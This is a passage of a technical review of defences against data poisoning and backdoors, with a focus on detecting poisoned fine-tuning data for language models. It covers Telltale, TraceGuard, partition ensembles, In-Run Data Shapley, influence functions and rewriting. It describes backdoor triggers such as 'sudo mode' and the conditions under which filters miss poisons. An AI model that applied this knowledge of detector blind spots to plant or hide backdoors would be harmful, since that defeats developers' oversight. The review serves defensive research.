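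Their own method, Telltale, therefore uses the whole shape of the loss curve. The defender trains a model normally and records the loss on every example after every epoch. Telltale discards the epochs before the validation loss levels off, because the curves differ more clearly afterwards. A small neural network compresses the rest of each curve into a short list of numbers, and a Fourier transform rewrites that list as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups examples that have enough close neighbours. DBSCAN does not require the number of clusters in advance, so it can leave a clean dataset as a single cluster.

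Against four backdoors with changed labels on CIFAR-10, Telltale found 97.2 to 99.9% of the poisons and flagged at most 0.23% of the clean pictures. Gao and colleagues also compared it with two earlier detectors, ASSET and CT, which both need a reference set. Each cell gives the share of poisons flagged and then the share of clean pictures flagged, in per cent:

| Detector | Narcissus | Partial backdoor | Clean dataset (clean pictures flagged) |
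|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 90.7 / 1.5 | 73.4 / 37.5 | 37.0 |
| CT | 12.0 / 8.3 | 96.8 / 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Telltale | 95.5 / 0.6 | 97.6 / 0.5 | 1.2 |

The method also works on sound, text and a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, where there are no classes to split. Gao and colleagues state that recall never fell below 95.52% and that false positives never exceeded 0.61%, but their results include exceptions, such as a recall of 94.65% on spoken digits and the 1.2% false positives in the table.

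Even with these low error rates, most flagged pictures can be clean. Narcissus used 25 poisons among 50,000 pictures. Telltale found about 24 of them but also flagged about 305 clean pictures, so only roughly 7% of its flags were correct.

It is less clear why the method works. Without the Fourier transform, recall fell to 83.3% and the share of clean pictures flagged rose to 40.1%, so the step evidently matters. But a Fourier transform alone only rescales the distances between points. The gain presumably comes from treating amplitude and phase as separate numbers. Gao and colleagues support the gain with experiments, not theory.

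### Patterns across captioned images

TraceGuard, Li and colleagues' filter for collections of captioned images, computes embeddings with CLIP instead of training a model on the suspect data. CLIP is a public pretrained model that represents images and text in the same space. TraceGuard then measures six features of each example, which capture three kinds of relationship.

A filter can check whether examples with similar pictures also have similar captions, and the reverse. If an attacker attaches the same phrase to many unrelated pictures, the captions will be similar even though the pictures are not. The filter can also check how often a phrase from a caption recurs in the collection, and whether deleting a phrase makes the caption more like those of similar pictures.

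No single feature exposes every attack. At a cutoff that flags 5% of clean examples, phrase frequency alone found every poison of one attack, but the best single feature against another, BadCLIP, found just 28%. TraceGuard therefore combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place an example in their top 10%. It takes the ranking that agrees best with the others and considers removing the top fraction *p*, for several values of *p*. Let *c* be the average count inside that fraction minus the average count outside it. TraceGuard chooses the *p* that maximises

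*p* · (*c* − 2)

among those with *c* of at least 1. Suppose *c* is 3.5 for the top 5%, 3.2 for the top 10% and 2.3 for the top 20%. The expression is then 0.075, 0.12 and 0.06, so TraceGuard picks 10%.

TraceGuard then revises the selection. If a phrase is common among the selected examples but rare elsewhere, TraceGuard can switch to all examples containing that phrase. If there is no such phrase, it looks for a sharp drop in the feature values near the top of a ranking. Against the MP-Nav attack, the revision raised recall from 5% to 100% and cut the share of clean data removed from 20.1% to 4.4%.

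TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of poisons and 5.4% of clean examples across 19 attack configurations, compared with 46.9% and 23.0% for the best competing filter. In 13 configurations, the measure of attack success was at most 1% after training on the filtered data.

These averages depend heavily on the choice of CLIP model. Li and colleagues repeated the detection tests with four other pretrained encoders and the same settings. Average recall over the 19 attacks ranged from 28% to 72%, depending on the encoder. Recall against the BadCLIP++ attack fell from 100% to 1% with a slightly different version of CLIP. The default settings evidently suit the default encoder, and a defender facing a new attack would not know which encoder to choose.

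TraceGuard also had trouble with several attacks at once, because it ends up with a single suspicious set. In a collection with four attacks, it found at least 90% of the poisons from three of them but under 1% from the fourth, BadCLIP++. When the collection contained only BadCLIP++ and a simple patch backdoor, it found every BadCLIP++ poison but only 4.7% of the patch poisons.

### Poisons that look like ordinary exercises

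A test on text, also published in September 2026, had a very different result. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026), the attacker wants a fine-tuned model to reveal questions that other people contributed to its training data. Each poison pairs a request for a question on some topic, such as matrices, with a normal mathematics question. This teaches the model to answer such requests with questions from its training data. With 50 poisons, the attacker could recover 8.84% of other people's questions almost word for word from one model, up from 2.38%.

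Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisons with 5,040 clean examples and tried three detectors of anomalous text. They ran each one on the instructions alone, the responses alone and the two together. They also had a language model judge the quality and safety of every example. To compare the results they used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is 1 for a perfect filter and close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0. The best F1 was 0.378, from the CVDD detector applied to the responses, with a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388. Five of the ten set-ups found no poisons. The language-model judge scored 0.024, about the same as flagging 2% of the examples at random. Even the best filter would leave about 60 poisons, more than the 50 that had already been enough.

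The main difference from TraceGuard's tests is that these filters could not use a pattern that the poisons share. TraceGuard compares examples across the whole collection, so a phrase or mismatch that recurs in hundreds of them stands out. Anomaly detectors learn what normal text looks like and score each text against it. A request for an exercise, followed by an exercise, looks normal in a collection of mathematics exercises, and a judge reading one example at a time has no reason to flag it.

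The 100 poisons did, however, repeat only about five different instructions. On the instructions alone, one detector flagged about 100 texts with a precision of 2% and a recall of 40%, so it must have found two poisoned instructions out of five. Furukawa and Oprea had removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, which also removed the repetition. Counting repeated instructions might have exposed the attack. An attacker could respond by varying the wording, and a dataset with many legitimate requests for exercises would make the poisons harder to notice.

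Awkward wording is another clue in text, and it tends to raise perplexity. In *BhashaGuard*, Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026) filter training data for Hindi classifiers by perplexity. They test the filter on two attacks, one that inserts a rare word and one that adds a natural sentence meaning "I bought last week". The filter reduced the attacks' average success rates by 46.4% and 44.1%.

### Choosing how much to remove

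Even with a good ranking, the defender must decide how many examples to remove. Tran and colleagues ask for an upper limit on the number of poisons and remove 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, they remove 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at most 6.7% are poisons if the limit is correct. If the target class actually contains 1,000 poisons, at least 625 remain. Layek and colleagues consider it a weakness that such methods need to know the approximate share of poisons or the target class. A defender could realistically set the limit too low, because a small share of poisons can be enough for an attack. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that, in tests on models of program code, backdoors succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned.

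The size test in activation clustering needs a similar limit, the largest share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned. Furukawa and Oprea set their detectors to flag 2% of the texts, which was the true share of poisons, so their results may overstate how well the detectors work.

Telltale and TraceGuard avoid such a guess by determining the amount from the data, but they depend on other settings. Telltale's clustering needs a radius and a minimum number of neighbours, which Gao and colleagues set to 5 and 4 in their experiments. TraceGuard's rule can remove too many clean examples or miss poisoned ones. When a quarter of a collection came from the TokenSwap attack, it removed half the collection, including every poisoned example and a third of the clean ones. Against the Concept-Guided Backdoor attack, it found all the poisoned examples when they made up 10% of the data, but only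 3.4% of them when they made up 20%.

Even when the exact number of poisons is known, a filter that ranks examples poorly will miss many of them. Li and colleagues tested this on a collection in which half the examples were TokenSwap poisons, comparing TraceGuard with a simple cut that removed the most suspicious examples up to the true share of poisons. Both removed half the data, but TraceGuard found 92.1% of the poisons and the simple cut found 50.8%, barely better than chance. The attack's success rate after training was 4.4% with TraceGuard and 20.3% with the simple cut.

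### What a filter does to a clean dataset

Gao and colleagues point out that most real datasets contain no poison, so filters usually run on clean data. Spectral signatures remove a fixed number of examples even when none are poisoned. With a limit of 250 poisons, they remove 7.5% of the pictures in a clean CIFAR-10. TraceGuard also always removes something, because if no fraction passes its test, it removes the smallest fraction it considers. This helps explain why it removed 5 to 20% of the clean collections mentioned earlier.

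Telltale flagged about 620 images (1.2%) in a clean copy of CIFAR-10. When Gao and colleagues replaced DBSCAN with k-means and set the number of clusters to two, it flagged 51%. Activation clustering has the same problem because it also splits every class in two and relies on a later test to identify the clean classes.

The clean examples that a filter removes are not a random sample. Gao and colleagues found that, in two of the backdoor tests, the trained model had misclassified about 59% of the clean pictures that Telltale flagged. Some of these may have been mislabelled, in which case deleting them does no harm. Others may have been rare or difficult cases, which are the most important to keep in the training data.

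## Why defences that retrain do not scale to large fine-tuned models

A filter's flag does not prove that an example is poisoned. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the flagged examples, which takes minutes for a small image classifier and can take days for a large language model. Whether a defence is practical therefore depends on how many training runs it needs.

Defenders retrain to score examples, to get a clean model after removing the suspicious ones, and to build an ensemble, a group of models that vote on each answer. Scoring takes by far the most compute, because the number of training runs grows with the number of examples.

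### Counting the runs

For a training set of *n* examples, leave-one-out takes *n* + 1 training runs. Data Shapley takes about *m* × *n* runs if the defender samples *m* random orders of the examples, or fewer with early stopping, and the exact formula takes 2^*n*. According to Lin and colleagues, the best earlier estimator of Shapley values needed on the order of *n* log log *n* runs. Their regression needs on the order of *k* log *n*, where *k* is the number of examples that really affect the output.

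Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 50,000 examples using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and this takes 20 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed by keeping the model's own parameters fixed and training only a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Suppose also that training on half of the data takes half the time.

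| Use of retraining | Training runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One retrain after filtering | 1 | 20 |
| Ensemble of 500 models, each trained on 1/500 of the data | 500 short ones | About 20, plus start-up time |
| Regression on 12,500 random subsets | 12,500 | 125,000 |
| Leave-one-out | 50,001 | 1 million |
| Data Shapley with 100 random orders | 5 million | 50 million |
| Exact Data Shapley | About 10^15,051 | Out of reach |

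Leave-one-out would take 1,000 GPUs six weeks. Lin and colleagues trained about 12,500 models to trace one backdoor in CIFAR-10, and nobody knows whether as many would be enough for a language model. All these figures are for one training run per subset, so averaging out the randomness of training would multiply them. The computation might also be wasted, because leave-one-out scores each of several duplicate poisoned examples near zero.

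The 20 GPU-hours are an assumption, but a published experiment suggests they are realistic. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 50,000 examples of tool use in under two hours on one GPU. They split the data among 500 adapters, but processed the same total amount of text as in a single run. Computation grows roughly in proportion to model size, so an eight-billion-parameter model would take up to 16 hours, and longer texts or more passes through the data would add to that. Even at two hours per run, leave-one-out would take 100,000 GPU-hours.

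### When retraining is affordable

Leave-one-out retraining can be feasible for small fine-tuning sets. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA on one GPU, making five passes through the data in 4.4 minutes. If a set of 1,000 examples took that long, leave-one-out would need about 73 GPU-hours, or three days on one GPU.

A defender can also score contributors instead of examples. With 50 contributors, leave-one-out takes 51 training runs, or about 1,000 GPU-hours in the illustrative case. Exact Shapley values still take too much compute, since 20 contributors require 2^20 runs, about a million.

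Retraining once after filtering takes no more compute than the original fine-tuning run, however large the dataset. The scaling problem therefore comes from retraining to score the examples in a large dataset one at a time.

### Ensembles trained on separate parts of the data

Retraining can also limit the harm that poisons do without identifying them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each, and returns the answer with the most votes. A hash function assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content. For images, the hash is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by *k*. An attacker who inserts one example therefore changes only one part, and at most one vote. The method also sorts the examples and fixes the random seeds, so that an unchanged part always produces the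 same model.

Suppose the winning answer has *v*_1 votes and the runner-up has *v*_2. The answer is then guaranteed to survive

*r* = ⌊(*v*_1 − *v*_2) / 2⌋

insertions or removals. If a tie would go to the runner-up, *v*_2 counts as one higher. With 50 models, of which 30 vote "stop", 14 "speed limit" and 6 something else, *r* is 8 if "stop" wins ties. Eight poisons could at worst switch eight votes and make it 22 to 22, and a ninth could change the answer. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different part. The guarantee can never exceed *k*/2.

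This guarantee, called a certificate, does not require a reference set or any assumption about what poisons look like. It holds even if the poisons are already in the data. If at most eight of the examples were inserted, an ensemble trained without them would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger alone would not fool a model trained on clean data.

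However, a certificate does not show that the answer is correct. An attacker with enough poisons to reach most of the parts could make most of the models agree on a wrong answer, and the certificate would then be large.

Each example goes into only one model, so the total training time need not rise. In practice it rose with the number of models, because each has some fixed start-up time. The accuracy also suffers, because each model sees only 1/*k* of the data:

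| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of the ensemble | Accuracy of a single member | Median certificate | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | 23.2% | None | 5 hours |

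The median certificate is the number of changes to the training data at which half of the test pictures still have a correct and guaranteed answer. A model can learn something about digits from 20 to 50 examples, so the digit data can be split into thousands of small parts. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the certificate, because weak models disagree more. Even the best certificate, nine changes, is far below the 75 to 500 poisons in the CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier. Those attacks might still fail against the ensemble, since the certificate is based on the pessimistic assumption that a single poison can control a model.

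*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on this method by letting each part of the data contribute to several models. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least *s* clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly *n*/*s* poisoned examples in a training set of *n*. If the conjecture is true, partition ensembles that use the most data-efficient learner come within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may not be much more to gain.

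A learner that needs fewer examples therefore allows a stronger guarantee, and fine-tuning a pretrained model usually needs far fewer than training from scratch. Ghitu and Wicker gave each of their 500 adapters only 100 examples. The ensemble chose the right tool for a request 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call a different tool.

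The main burden comes after training, because the developer has to store all 500 adapters and run them on every request. On one GPU, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, which reduced the GPU's capacity from 12,000 requests an hour to 24. Spreading the work over 500 GPUs restores the speed but doesn't reduce the total computation. Adapting only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but lowered the accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

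Long answers are harder to guarantee than a choice of tool, because one changed token can alter everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker also trained ensembles of 20 chatbots on pairs of better and worse responses. With simple voting, they could guarantee only about the first six tokens of a response against one change to the data, and on average less than one token against nine changes. They had more success when they guaranteed only that an attacker could not force a particular harmful response.

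Voting can still help against attacks far too large for any certificate to cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the response pairs to promote names such as Tesla, the attack did worse against the ensemble than against a single model in every comparison. Where the attack had worked best, its success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. One possible reason is that each chatbot in the ensemble was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned pairs. Another is that a name will usually lose the vote if it appears in fewer than half of the chatbots' answers.

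### Poison that is already in the base model

Training an adapter takes little compute because it leaves the base model unchanged, including any backdoor in it. Filtering the fine-tuning data can't find poison that was in the pretraining data. Retraining after filtering doesn't help, because every run starts from the same base model.

Scores and ensembles can also fail when the backdoor is already in the base model. If the model misbehaves on triggered inputs whatever the developer fine-tunes it on, leaving out any one example makes no difference to that behaviour, so every example has a value near zero. In a partition ensemble, all *k* models may inherit the backdoor and vote for the attacker's answer.

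Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes weakens such a backdoor. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding clean examples makes some attacks less successful but does not protect against all of them. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in command-line agents survived three stages of fine-tuning on clean data.

Adapters made by other people raise the same problem. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). Users often merge one with a base model after at most a quick check. Poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter, and the user usually has no training data to filter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that attackers can hide a backdoor in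 the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers.

Even if defenders had the training data, filtering it would not always work. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) studies an attack in which a shared adapter makes a model refuse certain requests. Its experiments tested a filter on the adapter's training data, 1% of which was poison. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisons, about as many as discarding half at random would.

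### Shapley values from a single run

If the poison is in the data that the developer trains on, the developer can estimate Shapley values with much less compute. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) present In-Run Data Shapley, which computes the values while the model is training. It values each example's contribution to one training step at a time, then adds up that example's values over all the steps.

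Let *v* be a reference example and let the utility of a step be how much it lowers the loss on *v*. By the approximation behind gradient matching and TracIn, a step on a batch *B* lowers that loss by about

η · Σ ∇L(*v*; θ) · ∇L(*z*; θ)

where the sum runs over the examples *z* in *B*, and η is the learning rate divided by the batch size. Each example adds its own term to this sum, and the term is the same whichever other examples are in the batch. Its Shapley value for the step is therefore just that term, with no need to try different subsets. Over the whole run,

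φ(*z*) ≈ Σ_t η_t · ∇L(*v*; θ_t) · ∇L(*z*; θ_t)

where the sum covers the steps *t* in which *z* was in the batch. With several reference examples, the defender adds up the values for each.

Wang and colleagues point out that this is the same score as the original version of TracIn. A second-order version also uses the Hessian of the loss on *v* to account for the other examples in the batch. It gives less credit to examples with many near-copies. When the team predicted the change in loss at each step, the relative error was generally under 10% with the first-order version and under 4% with the second-order version.

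Ordinary Data Shapley, which relies on retraining, averages an example's contribution over many possible models. In-Run Data Shapley measures the example's contribution to the one model the developer trained, which is usually what a defender wants to know. But In-Run values ignore how leaving the example out from the start would have changed later training steps.

Computing a separate gradient for every example would still be slow. Wang and colleagues avoid it with a shortcut for the dot products. In a simple layer of a network, an example's gradient is a table with one entry for every pair of an input *a*_i and an output error *b*_j, and the entry is their product. The dot product of two such tables is

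(*a* · *a*′)(*b* · *b*′)

For example, if one example has *a* = (1, 2) and *b* = (3, 1), and the other has *a*′ = (0, 1) and *b*′ = (2, −1), the two short dot products are 2 and 5, so the dot product of the full gradients is their product, 10. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this requires two calculations on lists of 1,000 entries, which training already computes, instead of one on tables of a million entries.

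Wang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that takes about four days to train on one GPU. The first-order version took hardly longer than normal training, and the second-order version took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times as fast as computing every gradient separately.

They then trained the model on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection that its makers had already cleaned. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. When the team removed these texts and retrained, the model reached the same loss in about 25% fewer training steps. Many of the removed texts were low quality, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that others may simply have differed from the reference data.

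The method can also link texts that share few words. Wang and colleagues had a language model write new passages on the same topic as a training text, then sorted about 320,000 training texts by their value for those passages. The original text ranked 146th on average with the first-order version, 292nd with influence functions, and about 20,900th with a search for matching words. This could help trace poisons whose wording varies, although the experiments were about copyright and data quality rather than attacks.

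Backdoors remain difficult to detect because their harm may not appear on a clean reference set. It would appear on an affected input, but In-Run Data Shapley needs its reference examples before training starts, a limitation that *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also stresses. A defender who discovers the attack later can approximate the values from saved checkpoints, as TracInCP does.

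The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, while most language model developers use the Adam optimiser. Adam uses earlier gradients as well as the current one and scales the step separately for each parameter, so the model does not move in the direction that the formula assumes. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.11 between values computed for plain gradient descent and the true contributions under Adam. The correlation was 0.84 in a comparison within a single Adam run, so the mismatch may be milder than the lower figure suggests.

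Ding and colleagues' version for Adam gave estimates that correlated above 0.99 with the measured effect of individual steps, and training ran at 95% of normal speed on GPT-2 small. If that speed held for the illustrative fine-tuning run of 20 GPU-hours, computing the values would take about one extra GPU-hour, compared with a million for leave-one-out. Filtering by these values improved accuracy modestly, with a classifier reaching 88.8% after they removed the lowest-valued 10% of 5,000 film reviews, compared with 87.0% after they removed 10% at random. They tested only small models and no poisoned data.

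### Removing the effect of poisons without a full retrain

Once the defender has a list of suspected poisoned examples, the most reliable remedy is to retrain from scratch without them. Even that single run may be too expensive for a large model trained in full, so unlearning methods try to remove the examples' effect from the existing model instead.

In *Δ-Influence*, Li and colleagues compared retraining with four such methods, using the same lists of flagged pictures. The simplest was to continue training the poisoned model on the remaining data. This stopped the attacks about as well as retraining from scratch, with much less computation, and on Imagenette it left the model noticeably more accurate.

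Continued training only stops using the flagged pictures, but two other methods, SCRUB and SSD, act on them directly. SCRUB raises the model's loss on them, and SSD weakens the parameters that matter most for them. Both stopped the attacks but made the model much less accurate, because most of the flagged pictures were clean and the model lost what it had learned from them. The last method, BadT, did not stop the attacks.

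Wrongly flagging clean data can lower a model's accuracy even with exact retraining. For the *BadNets* attack on Imagenette, plain EK-FAC flagged about 3,000 clean pictures and Δ-Influence about 900. Retraining without the flagged pictures cut the attack's success rate to under 1% in both cases, but accuracy was 68.7% with EK-FAC and 79.7% with Δ-Influence.

Continued training would probably not work as well on language models. Halloran and Bhatt cite earlier work in which backdoors persisted through later safety training. The defender also has little reason to take the risk with an adapter, since training a replacement takes 20 GPU-hours. Unlearning would save far more compute if the poison were in the pretraining data.

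### Rewriting the examples

A developer can also change every example before training so that the poisons lose their effect, without having to identify them. Halloran and Bhatt have a language model rewrite the whole fine-tuning set. For each example, their program finds the most similar texts in a collection of harmless ones and gives them to the model as a guide. The developer then fine-tunes on the rewritten examples in the usual way.

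With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, rewriting took 1.1 minutes, and the total time for rewriting, training and testing rose 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Rewriting takes one pass through the data, so the time it takes should grow in proportion to the number of examples. A similar percentage increase would add about 8 GPU-hours to the illustrative run.

Rewriting guided by harmless texts cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7% across five backdoors and four models. Without the guide, rewriting reduced it only to 40.2%. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that the guide makes a harmless result more likely, but their theorem does not quantify the increase. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the backdoors still worked 44.6% of the time, which is too often for a developer to rely on rewriting alone.

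Rewriting also reduced the harm from poisons without a trigger. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the same model on 5,000 examples, 2% of them malicious, and its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 72.0%. With rewriting, it rose only to 33.4%.

When a clean fine-tuning set was rewritten, average scores on seven benchmarks stayed the same for one model and rose by 0.4 to 2.4 points for the other three. Rewriting is probably less useful against poisons that read like normal text. When Graf and colleagues tested it on web comments, most of these poisons survived.

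### Planting a harmless backdoor

In *P2P*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) leave the poisoned examples in the training set and try to override them with a harmless backdoor. The defender takes 20 to 30% of the examples, adds a known trigger to each, and gives it a new label that corresponds to the old one. In a set with the labels 0 and 1, for instance, 0 becomes 2 and 1 becomes 3. The model trains on these examples together with the originals.

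When the model is in use, the defender adds the harmless trigger to every input and converts the new labels back to the old ones, 2 to 0 and 3 to 1. The attacker's trigger mostly pushes the model towards one of the old labels, which are no longer valid answers. For tasks with free-form answers, the defender uses a fixed prefix before the answer instead of a new label.

Zhao and colleagues tested P2P on film reviews, with 2% of the data poisoned in most of the attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, P2P reduced the success rates of six attacks from nearly 100% to between 4.1% and 10.7%. On Qwen-3-8B, one attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0.3%, but another's fell only to 13.8%. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed the same or rose slightly. By comparison, a filter called Onion reduced the success rate of the *BadNets* attack on Llama-3.1-8B to 25.8% but left another attack's at 94.2%.

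According to the theory behind P2P, the attack success rate should go to zero, but it did not in these tests. This may be partly because the defender draws the examples for the harmless backdoor from the suspect data. Some of those examples will be poisoned, and they link the attacker's trigger to one of the new labels.

P2P needs only one training run, though the extra examples make it longer. But the protection depends on adding the harmless trigger to every input, and without it the attacker's backdoor presumably still works. The poisoned examples also stay in the dataset, so anyone else who trains on it needs their own defence, and the developer still doesn't know which contributor supplied them.

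## Finding poison in the fine-tuning data of language models

To find out which contributor supplied the poisoned examples, a developer has to identify those examples. With a language model, the developer usually starts from an affected input, such as a request that the model answered but should have refused. The developer then ranks the fine-tuning examples by how closely they are connected to that input, either by estimating influence from gradients or by comparing embeddings. Comparing embeddings takes less computation and, in two studies by the same group, found the poisoned examples far more reliably. Other researchers maintain that influence works better if the developer computes it well.

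### What has to be approximated

An influence score combines the gradient on the affected input, the inverse of the Hessian, and the gradient on a training example. For a model with seven billion parameters, one gradient takes up about 28 gigabytes, and the Hessian has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries.

LoRA makes the gradients manageable, because the defender needs them only for the added parameters. The small adapters used in most of the tests below add about two million parameters to a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, so a gradient takes up 8 megabytes. But the Hessian still has over four trillion entries, so defenders approximate its inverse. They usually first add a small number λ, called the damping, to the curvature in every direction so that the Hessian has an inverse.

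LiSSA, an iterative method that Koh and Liang also used, builds up the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient *g* as a series:

*H*⁻¹*g* = *g* + (*I* − *H*)*g* + (*I* − *H*)²*g* + …

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and the defender first scales *H* so that no curvature exceeds 1. Each new term requires one more product of *H* with a vector. After ten steps, the sum is almost exactly 2, the correct inverse, in a direction with curvature 0.5, but only about 10.5 instead of 100 in a direction with curvature 0.01. A short series is therefore accurate where the curvature is high but underestimates the inverse in flat directions, which the inverse Hessian should emphasise.

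DataInf, a method designed for LoRA, replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses:

((1/*n*) Σ *H*_i)⁻¹ ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *H*_i⁻¹

Each *H*_i describes a single training example and is simple enough to invert with a short formula. DataInf averages these inverses instead of inverting the average, and the resulting error grows as the examples differ more. If two examples have curvatures of 1 and 4, the correct inverse is 1/2.5 = 0.4, but DataInf gives (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The crudest option omits the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients, as TracIn does.

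The defender can instead compare embeddings by running each training example and the affected input through the fine-tuned model, taking the last layer's embedding of the last token, and measuring how similar the two embeddings are. The similarity score does not estimate how training on the example changed the model, since a text the model never trained on could score just as high.

### Matching a trigger to its poisons

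Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, compared embedding similarity with LiSSA, DataInf and plain gradient products. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA to refuse harmful requests unless they ended in a trigger such as "sudo mode". They then checked whether each method, given a new request with a trigger, ranked training examples with the same trigger highest.

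| Triggers in the data | Top match correct: influence methods | Top match correct: embeddings | Matching poisons found: influence methods | Matching poisons found: embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72–82% | 100% | 73–79% | 98–100% |
| 3 | 31–52% | 100% | 21–35% | 95–99% |
| 5 | 16–43% | 96–100% | 18–27% | 89–91% |

The last two columns give the share of matching poisons that a method found when it returned as many examples as there were matching poisons.

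The data contained equal numbers of each kind of request. If requests without a trigger counted as one kind, as the description suggests, a random guess would be correct 50% of the time with one trigger and 17% with five. With five triggers, the worst influence score was no better than chance.

However, this is an odd test of a filter, because it measures how well a method sorts poisons by trigger, while a defender mainly wants to separate poisons from clean examples. With five triggers, about five sixths of the data would be poison, and a match counts as wrong if it is a poison with a different trigger. A defender who planned to delete every poison would consider many of those matches successes.

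In another experiment, closer to a defender's problem, Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful examples with 230 harmless ones. This 8% poison raised the share of harmful requests that Llama answered from 0.24% to about 90%. The influence methods ranked a harmful example first for at most 7% of test prompts on Llama and 21% on Mistral. Ranking by embedding similarity did so for 98% and 96%, but only about ten of its top 20 examples were harmful on Llama and three on Mistral. Embedding similarity can therefore help an investigator find a poisoned example, but it can miss too many of the others to serve as a filter.

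### Three explanations for the poor results

Li and colleagues attribute part of the failure to approximation error. They argue that with LoRA the Hessian has curvature in relatively few directions, so its damped inverse is close to *I*/λ, with an error of about ‖*H*‖/λ². Ranking examples by influence then reduces to comparing their gradients. Consistent with this, LiSSA and plain gradient products had the same accuracy in five of the six backdoor tests.

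The argument needs a stronger condition, though, because *I*/λ approximates the damped inverse well only if the curvature is small compared with the damping. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the Hessian has a curvature of 4 in one direction and 0 in all the others. The damped inverse is about 0.24 in that direction and 10 elsewhere, whereas *I*/λ is 10 everywhere. Training gradients tend to lie in the directions where the curvature is large. The explanation may well be right about these heavily damped estimates, but it doesn't rule out better ones.

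Incomplete convergence is another possible cause, since fine-tuning may stop well short of the minimum that the influence formula assumes. The team found that the influence methods had low, fluctuating accuracy throughout fine-tuning, while embeddings remained accurate.

The team's remaining explanation, which it considers the most fundamental, is that influence functions are defined by changes in the parameters, and these may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless data moved the parameters a distance of 0.13, as did fine-tuning it on harmful data. But the harmless data changed the share of harmful requests answered by 0.24 percentage points, while the harmful data changed it by about 91. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because distance doesn't measure direction. An influence score also uses the gradient on the affected input, so two parameter changes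 of the same length can get very different scores.

### Tracing known bad examples instead of the model's answers

Gradient-based methods find poison much better if the defender chooses the target carefully. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) added 97 unsafe conversations to about 41,700 others (0.23% of the total). They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B and ranked the training examples with a method based on LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. LESS compresses LoRA gradients to a few thousand numbers, adjusts them for the Adam optimiser and compares their directions.

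When the search started from the fine-tuned model's own harmful answers, only 14 of the 100 highest-ranked examples were unsafe. A long harmful answer consists mostly of ordinary tokens such as "and" and "the", whose gradients were almost useless for finding unsafe examples. The gradients for tokens such as "poison" and "weapon" were much more useful, but adding all the gradients together obscured them.

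When the answers are long, the DABUF method replaces them with known unsafe examples. A safety classifier flags fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, people check them, and DABUF looks for other examples whose gradients are similar to those of the verified ones. For both models, just over half of the top 100 examples were now unsafe, and recall was about 53%. Some of these unsafe examples may have been ones that people had already verified, since those come from the same training set.

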